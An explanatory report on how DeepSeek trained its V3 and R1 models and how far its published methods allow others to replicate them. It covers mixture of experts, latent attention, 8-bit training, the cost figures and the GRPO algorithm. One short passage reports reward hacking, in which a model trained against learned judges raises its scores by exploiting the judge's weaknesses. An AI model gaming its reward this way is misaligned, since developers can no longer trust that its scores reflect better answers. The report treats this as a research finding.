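# DeepSeek's published training methods for V3 and R1: replication, safety assessments and proliferation

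## What DeepSeek published and the background needed to follow it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 to build large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 the company released its V3 model, with a long technical report on how it had trained the model at low cost. In January 2025 it released R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, also with a training report. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. A week after R1's release, the chip designer Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) attributes the loss to the shock of R1.

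Anyone could download both models and read how DeepSeek had made them. Once a company publishes a training method in enough detail for a skilled outside team to attempt it, the company cannot withdraw that information as it could a product. Some of those teams may work for developers or states that take few precautions. People in AI policy call the spread of a capability, or of the means of building it, proliferation, and they have argued over V3 and R1 as a case of it since their release.

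### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. Developers start with random weights and a huge collection of text. At each position $t$ they look at the probability that the network gave to the token $x_t$ that really came next, and they adjust the weights $\theta$ to make this loss smaller:

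$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A low loss means the network rarely gives the true next token a small probability. DeepSeek trained V3 to reduce this loss over 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably do more than that. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as an exam paper would. In the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe V3's pretraining text as web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added machine-written data, but acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The text also included a great deal of worked mathematics and code. They credit this for the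 later training's success, because the base model could already produce plausible solutions some of the time, and training could reinforce them.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model to imitate good answers to example prompts, usually with the same loss as before. This gives them close control over style and format, but someone has to write or generate the examples, and their quality limits the result. Guo and colleagues add that answers written by people tend to leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering that a model might learn most from.

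Reinforcement learning (RL) does without an answer to copy. The model generates its own answers $o$ to a question $q$, something assigns each a reward $r$, and training shifts the weights so that high-reward answers become more likely. In symbols, developers try to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(q,o)\,]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, seen as a way of choosing answers. Nearly everything then depends on where $r$ comes from. The usual source had been a learned judge, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The alternative is a verifiable reward, which a rule or program sets. For R1's mathematics questions, DeepSeek gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not; for programming questions, it ran the code against tests.

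Scoring answers with a rule takes little compute and is hard to exploit. When DeepSeek used learned judges, it ran into reward hacking, in which a model raises its scores by finding a weakness in the judge rather than by improving its answers. But a rule only works when a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its final answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved results. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer trace allows more computation, and it also lets the model write down intermediate results. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the trace can take whatever form leads to correct answers most often.

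### What OpenAI showed in September 2024 and what it withheld

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and showed that RL on reasoning traces worked very well. Its main evidence was the models' scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems on a single try (a measure known as pass@1), o1-preview solved 45%, and the full o1, not yet released, solved 74%. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computation for RL, and also rose as it let the model think longer on each question.

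So rivals learned that the approach worked and kept improving with scale, but not how to do it. OpenAI described a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" without naming it or disclosing the training data, the settings or how the reward worked. Outsiders could not tell whether a program or a trained model assigned the reward, or whether it applied to whole answers or single steps. OpenAI also hid the raw traces and showed users a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, keeping traces usable for monitoring, and "competitive advantage". Hiding the traces also prevented others from training models on them.

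Even the little that OpenAI disclosed about o1-preview was a strong hint for a capable laboratory. DeepSeek released R1-Lite, its first reasoning model, on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, although OpenAI had not published its training method.

### DeepSeek's disclosures in order

DeepSeek (2026) keeps a dated list of its model releases on its website. With the research papers and code added, the main disclosures are these:

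- **February 2024, DeepSeekMath.** In a paper on a small mathematics model, Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1.
- **May 2024, V2.** DeepSeek published the weights and a report that introduced multi-head latent attention, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it generates text. V3 uses it too.
- **26 December 2024, V3.** The weights came with a technical report on the design, the training and the computing time.
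- **20 January 2025, R1.** DeepSeek released R1 itself, R1-Zero (a sister model that it trained by RL directly on the V3 base model) and six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek (2025) put them under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, and expressly allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers.
- **Last week of February 2025, code.** The company published several of the software libraries behind V3, including DualPipe, which schedules training work across many chips.
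- **September 2025, the *Nature* version of R1.** The journal published a revised paper with a much longer supplement on settings, data and computing time.
- **24 April 2026, V4 preview.** Weights and a report appeared for two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September, also with open weights under the MIT License, as Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.
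- **October to December 2026, inference code.** DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software with which it serves its models to customers, on 20 October. At the start of December it added the code that it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The December 2024 report on V3 still explains a fair amount about how DeepSeek builds models now. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company's newer models keep V3's mixture-of-experts layers and its method of balancing work among the experts, both with changes, and also keep multi-token prediction, an extra training objective, unchanged. It is less certain whether DeepSeek will stay this open. On 3 December 2026 it posted a policy that set safety conditions on releasing its most capable weights, and it had taken the policy down by the next day, as the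 Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### What it released and what it kept

The term "open source" is too broad to be useful here, because a developer can publish any of the following without the others: the weights, which let others run and modify the model; the method, meaning the training stages and algorithms; the hyperparameters, which are the numerical settings of a training run, such as how far each step moves the weights; the training data; the training code; and the inference code, which runs the finished model.

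| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes, with R1-Zero and six smaller models |
| Method | Yes | Yes, in more detail from September 2025 |
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Hardly any in January 2025, most of them later |
| Training data | No, only its size and general sources | No, only types and numbers of questions |
| Training code | Some components, in February 2025 | No |
| Inference code | Yes | Yes, shared with V3 |

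DeepSeek announced R1 as a "fully open-source model", but the release was incomplete. Within about a week, the AI platform company Hugging Face had started a project to rebuild the missing parts, which its *Open-R1* identifies as the training pipeline and the synthetic data. DeepSeek's wording was more exact when it later released DeepInfer. It referred to open models, operator libraries and inference frameworks, but not to training data or a full training pipeline, as quoted in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026).

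Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is the most careful outside inventory of what DeepSeek has disclosed, and it scores each disclosure separately. It credits DeepSeek for disclosing the stages of training, their objectives, the hardware and the amount of data, but not for giving access to the data or describing it well enough for someone else to assemble it. DeepSeek names the kinds of filtering it applied to its text but doesn't explain how it carried them out.

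The missing data matters a lot for pretraining, because choosing and cleaning trillions of tokens is skilled work and the V3 report gives little help with it. I expect a laboratory with a few good engineers would have much less trouble with the RL stage, because contest problems with known answers are easy to find.

The expanded R1 paper gives the number of mathematics questions (26,000) and their average length, but not the questions. Another team could gather a comparable set.

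The released weights also let a team that starts from V3's base model skip roughly 95% of the computation needed to produce R1. Stanford CRFM calculates from DeepSeek's figures that V3 took about 2.8 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), and that getting from the base model to R1 took another 147,000.

The January 2025 report on R1 gave the GRPO formula but not the values to use in it. DeepSeek later published the learning rate, the number of answers sampled per question (16) and the number of questions per training step (32). Teams that reproduced results in early 2025 had to find workable settings themselves, so their success is evidence of what teams could do with less detail than DeepSeek has now published.

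### Three levels of replication

Reports that someone "replicated R1" can mean very different things.

During R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek saw answers grow longer and the model begin to recheck its own work. This change in behaviour is the easiest result to reproduce. A team that sees it in a small model on a narrow task has good evidence that the published method does what DeepSeek described, but does not yet have a useful model.

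Reproducing a benchmark score is a more demanding form of replication. R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, and an outside team can try to match that result or the score of one of the smaller R1 models. A team can reach a high score by running RL itself or by training on traces that R1 has already generated, but only the first method tests the RL recipe.

Full-scale replication means building a model of R1's size and general ability. In the strictest sense, it includes pretraining. Few organisations can afford this, and those that can have little reason to copy a model they can download for free. If there are few full-scale replications, that would therefore be weak evidence that the published recipe is incomplete.

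None of the three establishes whether publication let others do what they otherwise could not, and how soon, which is the question that matters for proliferation. A successful replication shows that the recipe was sufficient for that team, but not that it was necessary. That depends on what the team could have done without it, given that o1 had already shown the idea worked and, as Stanford HAI notes, AI scientists around the world already knew some of DeepSeek's methods. The answer probably differs by developer. Without the recipe, a laboratory as strong as DeepSeek might have been delayed only by months, since DeepSeek itself needed ten weeks to follow o1-preview with a first reasoning model. A university group or a small company could have been delayed far longer, and the downloadable weights may have mattered more to them than the report.

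## How DeepSeek-V3 cut the cost of training and running a large model

DeepSeek put the computing cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The closest comparison at the time was Llama 3.1 405B, another downloadable model, from the American company Meta. Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024) that Meta used about 11 times as many GPU hours to train it as DeepSeek used for V3.

Developers pay for the arithmetic a model requires, the memory that holds the model, and the time chips spend waiting for data from other chips. Each of V3's main techniques reduces one of these costs. Some make training cheaper, and others mostly make the model cheaper to run.

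### Mixture of experts

V3 is a transformer, like nearly all large language models. Each of its 61 layers updates the vector (a list of numbers) that represents each token. The layer first runs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every weight to process every token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A dense model with ten times the weights therefore takes about ten times as much computation to train on the same text.

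A mixture of experts breaks this link between size and cost. In all but the first three layers of V3, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router chooses eight of the other 256. The router has a learned vector $e_i$ for each of those 256 experts. It multiplies this with the token's vector $u$ and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1:

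$$s_i = \sigma(u \cdot e_i)$$

The eight chosen experts, the set $T$, then process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores:

$$u' = u + E_{\text{shared}}(u) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(u), \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}$$

Each expert has about 44 million parameters, and together they hold roughly 656 billion of V3's 671 billion. A token uses only nine experts per layer, so it passes through 37 billion parameters in total.

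In a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers describe how they fitted the model to their hardware (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as the Llama model but needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

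That ratio accounts for nearly all of the gap in GPU hours, so most of the saving came from using only a small part of the network at a time. The Llama model needed 9.8 times the arithmetic per token, on a similar number of tokens, and took 11 times the GPU hours. DeepSeek therefore got only slightly more arithmetic out of each GPU hour than Meta did. This was still an achievement, because DeepSeek's chips had slower connections and a mixture of experts sends far more data between chips.

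The design doesn't save memory. The next token may need any of the experts, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes on eight of DeepSeek's GPUs. Someone who can tolerate slow output can use much less GPU memory. Zhao and colleagues mention a program called KTransformers that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that has one consumer graphics card and costs about $10,000.

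### Balancing the experts

Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training and improves, so the router sends it even more. The chips that hold these experts become overloaded while others sit idle, and the experts that receive few tokens learn little.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that grows when the load is uneven. It works, but it also pulls the weights away from the values that would predict text best, so developers have to make the term strong enough to keep the load balanced but not so strong that the model gets worse.

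For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bias, $b_i$. The router chooses the eight experts with the highest $s_i + b_i$ but weights their outputs using only the score $s_i$. After each training step, a program counts how many tokens each expert received, then lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount.

Suppose two experts are candidates for the last of the eight places, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. If the first has been overloaded for a while and its bias has fallen to −0.03, the second gets the token. This adjustment needs no extra loss term. DeepSeek still kept a very weak auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single piece of text, so its name for the method, "auxiliary-loss-free", is slightly too strong.

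### Latent attention and the memory cost of long texts

Attention compares each new token with a key for every earlier token. Each earlier token also has a value, which holds the information to pass on if the match is strong. Programs that run language models store these keys and values in a KV cache, because recomputing them for every new token would waste a lot of computation. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and the chip has to read all of it to produce each token. Zhao and colleagues explain that reading memory then limits the speed, leaving much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

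V3 runs attention in 128 parallel copies, called heads, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. A plain design would store this many numbers per token in each layer:

$$2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$$

Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. The layer multiplies the token's vector $h$ by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector $c$ of 512 numbers. Other learned matrices can recover the keys and values of each head $j$ from it:

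$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k_j = W^K_j\,c, \qquad v_j = W^V_j\,c$$

Rebuilding every key for every new token would cost a lot of arithmetic, but the program can avoid it. Attention needs only the product of the new token's query $q_j$ with each key, and

$$q_j \cdot (W^K_j c) = \big((W^K_j)^{\top} q_j\big) \cdot c$$

so the program can transform the query once and compare it directly with the compressed vectors. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

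Most current models record a token's position by rotating its keys and queries by an angle that depends on that position. This rotation would come between the two matrices and prevent the shortcut, so DeepSeek put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers that all the heads share. The cache then holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token and layer, about 57 times fewer than 32,768.

The published sizes are consistent. At two bytes per number, 576 numbers in each of V3's 61 layers come to 70,272 bytes per token, the same figure Zhao and colleagues report. An outside calculation in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) also uses 576 numbers per layer and gives about 0.07 megabytes per token for V2, which has 60 layers.

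However, the factor of 57 is relative to a design that V3's competitors had already abandoned. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The Llama model stores 2,048 numbers per layer, only 3.6 times as many as V3. It also has about twice as many layers, so its whole cache is 7.3 times as large, at 516 kilobytes per token against V3's 70. Qwen's cache is 4.7 times as large as V3's. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes and the Llama model about 52. The difference matters to a company serving many customers at once, because each conversation needs its own cache.

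For V2, DeepSeek trained two otherwise similar models of about 250 billion parameters to test whether compression made the model worse. The model with latent attention scored 59.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while using only 4% as much cache as the model with ordinary attention, which scored 57.5%.

Ordinary training on text doesn't use the key-value cache, so latent attention did little to lower V3's $5.576 million training cost. It mattered more for R1, because the model generates very large numbers of long answers during reinforcement learning.

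### Multi-token prediction

V3 learned to predict two tokens ahead as well as one. DeepSeek attached a small extra module, one layer deep, which takes the main model's internal state together with the next token and predicts the token after it. The training objective adds the module's loss to the main one:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{second}}$$

DeepSeek set $\lambda$ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and to 0.1 for the rest. It hoped the main model would learn more from each token if it also had to prepare for the token after next. The extra prediction makes each training step take slightly more compute, so it saves money in training only if it improves the model.

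After training, a developer can remove the module or use it to generate text faster. When used for generation, the module proposes a second token, which the main model checks while it computes the following step. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80 to 90% of these proposals and that generation becomes 1.8 times as fast. The figures are consistent, since an 85% acceptance rate would give an average of 1.85 tokens per step. The main benefit is a shorter wait for users, but the engineers acknowledge that the method slightly reduces the total number of tokens a busy system can produce.

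### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. V3 used an 8-bit format, FP8, for most of its large matrix multiplications. FP8 numbers take half the memory, and in principle the H800 multiplies them twice as fast.

Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so a program first has to scale each group of numbers to fit the range. If one number in a group is far larger than the rest, scaling the group to fit it pushes the smallest ones towards zero. DeepSeek limited this effect by using small groups, with a separate scale for every 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and every 128 by 128 block of weights.

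The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. It keeps only 13 binary digits of the fraction, and the errors build up over the thousands of products in one sum. To limit these errors, DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also left the most sensitive parts of the network, including attention and the router, in 16 bits or more.

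DeepSeek tested 8-bit (FP8) training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before adopting it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. They also say that no earlier large model with public weights had used FP8 in training, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

### DualPipe and the cost of moving data

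No single chip can hold V3, so DeepSeek spread its layers and experts over many. During training, each layer's experts were on 64 GPUs in eight servers. Every token had to travel to its eight chosen experts and back, in layer after layer. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as doing arithmetic.

US export rules made this worse. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with them. The chip is close to the more powerful H100 in most respects, but its links to other GPUs in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Those links are still about four times as fast as the network between servers.

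Because links inside a server are faster than the network between servers, DeepSeek designed the router to limit traffic between servers. It put 32 of each layer's 256 routed experts on each of eight servers, and allowed a token to use experts on at most four servers. The system sends one copy of the token to each of those servers, and the links inside the server then carry it to the chosen experts. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts were on eight different servers would have needed eight trips over the slower network.

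DeepSeek hid the remaining delay with a schedule called DualPipe. In pipeline training, different chips hold different layers, and small batches of text pass through them in turn, forwards to compute the predictions and then backwards to compute the adjustments. Chips at one end wait while the others work, leaving idle gaps called bubbles. DualPipe feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While a chip does the arithmetic for one batch, data for the other travels over the network. This requires each chip to hold two portions of the model, and up to 20 of the H800's processing units handle communication instead of arithmetic.

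Zhao and colleagues report that a training step on 2,048 GPUs took 19.9 seconds. The GPUs spent 14.0 seconds in the paired phase, but bubbles still left them idle for 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the step.

Communication also limits how fast V3 can answer. The engineers work through an ideal case in which each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Sending the tokens to their experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds in total. The system works on two batches in alternation, so each layer takes two such periods:

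$$61 \times 2 \times 121\ \mu\text{s} \approx 14.8\ \text{ms per token}$$

That allows at most 67 tokens per second for one user, however fast the chips compute. With the much faster links in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, the limit rises to about 1,200. These limits are theoretical, but they suggest that fast connections may matter as much as fast chips for running such a model quickly.

DeepSeek also saved on network hardware by connecting its servers through two layers of switches instead of three. Its engineers estimate that this costs about $4,390 per connected GPU, compared with $7,500 for three layers. V3 trained equally fast on this network and on a more conventional one. The $5.576 million figure doesn't include this saving because it is a rental price for GPU time.

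### What was new and how DeepSeek tested it

Most of these ideas were public before December 2024. Google researchers showed in 2017 that a mixture of experts worked in large language models. DeepSeek proposed using many small experts plus a shared one in a January 2024 paper, described latent attention in its V2 report that May, and published the bias method in August. Zhao and colleagues credit Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta with inspiring multi-token prediction. DualPipe builds on earlier pipeline schedules that split the backward pass into two parts to allow more flexible scheduling. V3's clearest novelties were fine-grained 8-bit training at this scale, DualPipe itself, and making all the methods work together in one run.

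The methods behind the largest savings could therefore have spread before the V3 report came out. A capable team could have read about the mixture of experts and latent attention seven months earlier. The report added evidence that the two worked together at 671 billion parameters, and it gave many of the settings.

In an ablation, researchers train a model with and without one component and compare the results. DeepSeek ran ablations on smaller models because testing each technique with another full-sized run would have cost millions of dollars per run. The V3 report gives results for two techniques on test models of about 229 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. All scores are percentages.

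| Version of the test model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced with an auxiliary loss | 68.3 | 70.7 | 40.2 |
| Balanced with biases | 67.2 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Predicting one token ahead | 67.5 | 72.3 | 44.5 |
| With multi-token prediction | 66.6 | 74.0 | 53.7 |

Both techniques seem to help with mathematics and programming, and both lowered the MMLU score by about a point. The gains look largest on HumanEval, where they amount to ten more solved problems for the biases and fifteen for multi-token prediction. With only 164 problems in the test and one training run of each version, chance could account for a good part of those gains. DeepSeek also saw gains on most tests with a smaller model, which makes a real benefit more likely, though how large it is remains uncertain.

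The ablations measure model quality. DeepSeek did not publish a comparable experiment on how many GPU hours 8-bit training or DualPipe saved at full scale. Outsiders can attribute a large part of the total saving to the small amount of computation V3 does per token, but they cannot divide the rest exactly among the other techniques.

### Checking the $5.576 million

DeepSeek estimated its costs by multiplying GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The first three rows below come from the V3 report, and the last from the expanded *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

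| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and RL | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero and R1, starting from V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The result depends directly on the price. At $3 per hour, V3 would have cost $8.4 million.

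A rough test is to ask whether the chips could have done the work in the stated time. With six operations per active parameter and token, pretraining required

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Spread over 2.664 million GPU hours, this comes to about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion, so the chips would have run at 35% of it. That is an ordinary rate, slightly below the 38 to 43% Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. A claim of a third as many hours would have been much harder to believe, because each chip would have had to exceed its 16-bit peak.

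The engineers' later paper allows a closer check. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of the peak. Their figure is higher mainly because it includes the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which the simple formula leaves out. They also report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, and

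$$54.25\ \text{days} \times 24\ \text{hours} \times 2{,}048\ \text{GPUs} \approx 2.67\ \text{million GPU hours}$$

This is within 0.2% of the V3 report's figure for pretraining. The agreement makes a careless error unlikely, but both numbers come from DeepSeek, probably from the same logs.

R1 cost about $294,000 to train, including the earlier R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU hours, at a cost of $202,000. R1 itself took roughly 80 hours on the same number of GPUs and cost $82,000, and generating the data for its supervised fine-tuning cost another $10,000. DeepSeek didn't publish these figures until September 2025, so the "$6 million" in news reports from January 2025 referred to V3 alone, even where the reports were about R1.

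### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek says in the V3 report that the figure excludes the costs of "previous research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms or data", as quoted in heise online's *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*. The figure therefore leaves out every abandoned design and test run, including those in the table of ablations. DeepSeek says that it never had to go back to an earlier point in the main run and repeat work.

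The estimate also excludes salaries, the cost of collecting and cleaning the text, and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek did not rent its GPUs, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* points out, so the $2 per hour stands in for what the company spent on buying and running them.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 GPU hours for V3's fine-tuning and RL presumably don't include training that model. The $294,000 for R1 is also incomplete, because DeepSeek first tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and gives no cost for those experiments.

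### Outside estimates

In January 2025, many commentators compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. This set the price of one DeepSeek training run against everything its rivals spent, including buildings, staff, research and future chips. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* had already warned against using the price of a final training run to judge what frontier models cost.

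In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, accepts the $6 million figure for the single run and says that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper by the time V3 was released. He considers V3 somewhat weaker than Sonnet, which he counts as another factor of two. A model like V3 could therefore cost about eight times less than the American models of a year before and still fit the trend. If "a few" means three to five, V3 actually cost between five and nine times less than Sonnet.

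The argument is logical, but it relies on two numbers that only Amodei can supply: Sonnet's cost and the size of V3's disadvantage. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he competed with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. A post on Hugging Face, *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, objects that he dated Sonnet by its original version but judged its programming ability by a newer one. If that is right, V3 was behind by less than the seven to ten months he gave. The trend would then have predicted a smaller fall in cost, so V3 would look better by comparison.

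The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 GPUs in total from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20, and that its total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion. Amodei repeats the GPU count, cautioning that no one can be certain of it, and values the chips at around $1 billion. He concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories.

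| What the figure covers | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| Further training for R1-Zero and R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek |
| Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A few tens of millions | Amodei |
| DeepSeek's Hopper chips | About $1 billion | Amodei, using SemiAnalysis's count |
| DeepSeek's servers | About $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |

These estimates are consistent. A company with a billion dollars' worth of chips can spend six million dollars on one training run and use the rest of its computing capacity for research, other models and serving customers.

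Which figure matters depends on the question. Total spending is the relevant figure for judging whether DeepSeek was a small outsider that had beaten much richer companies, and by SemiAnalysis's estimate it wasn't. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating what it would cost another team to repeat V3, because that team could read about the designs that worked and skip much of the research. The team would still have to assemble its own training text, hire engineers who can run 2,048 GPUs together for two months, and get access to the chips. Buying the chips would cost about $40 million, at the roughly $20,000 each implied by Amodei's valuation.

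So V3 lowered the cost of building such a model enough that many companies and most states could afford it, though a university group or a small start-up still could not.

### How far outsiders can check DeepSeek's account

Anyone with the weights can confirm how V3 is built, because the files contain the 257 experts per layer, the biases, the small matrices of latent attention and the extra prediction module. A program can count the parameters and measure the cache. Other developers have since used much of the same design in their own models, which suggests that it works well.

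Outsiders can't tell from the weights how much text DeepSeek used or how long the chips ran. Amodei notes in a footnote that they can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, training would have cost about twice as much, but the calculations above would have given the same results because they all use the company's own figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. No outside auditor has published an examination of DeepSeek's training logs.

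The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI systems, gives a training cost of $6 million in its entry *DeepSeek-V3*. Many news articles give the same figure, but all of these sources trace back to one table in DeepSeek's report, so they aren't independent evidence. A much better test would be for another developer to train a model of similar size and quality and publish its GPU hours. Without that, the strongest support for DeepSeek's figure is that it doesn't require unusual performance from the chips. Only DeepSeek knows how many failed experiments preceded the model.

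## Group relative policy optimization, step by step

GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero and R1, is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the standard method for reinforcement learning on language models.

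### PPO and its value model

The simplest way to learn from rewards is to make each answer more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, but this is very noisy. On an easy question nearly every answer earns a 1, so training reinforces all of them, including the ones that were right by luck. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from the reward earned. The result is the advantage, $A$. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

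Generating answers is slow, so developers usually generate a large batch and make several updates from it. After the first update, the model no longer matches the version that wrote the answers. PPO measures the gap at each token with a ratio:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $o_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the model as it now stands. PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

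$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven robot tasks, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

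PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that reads an unfinished answer and predicts the final reward. If $V_t$ is its prediction just before token $t$, and only the finished answer of $T$ tokens earns a reward $R$, the usual formula for the advantage is

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \ \text{ for } t<T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_T$$

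With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V_t$. With a smaller $\lambda$, the reward counts for less the further a token is from the end. At the common setting of 0.95, the reward has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, so nearly all of that token's advantage comes from changes in the value model's predictions.

This works only if the predictions are good, and on long reasoning they often aren't. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start, so the start reveals little about the final reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, applied the usual PPO practices to long reasoning. The answers suddenly became much shorter, and accuracy on AIME fell. The researchers traced the failure to biases in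 the value model.

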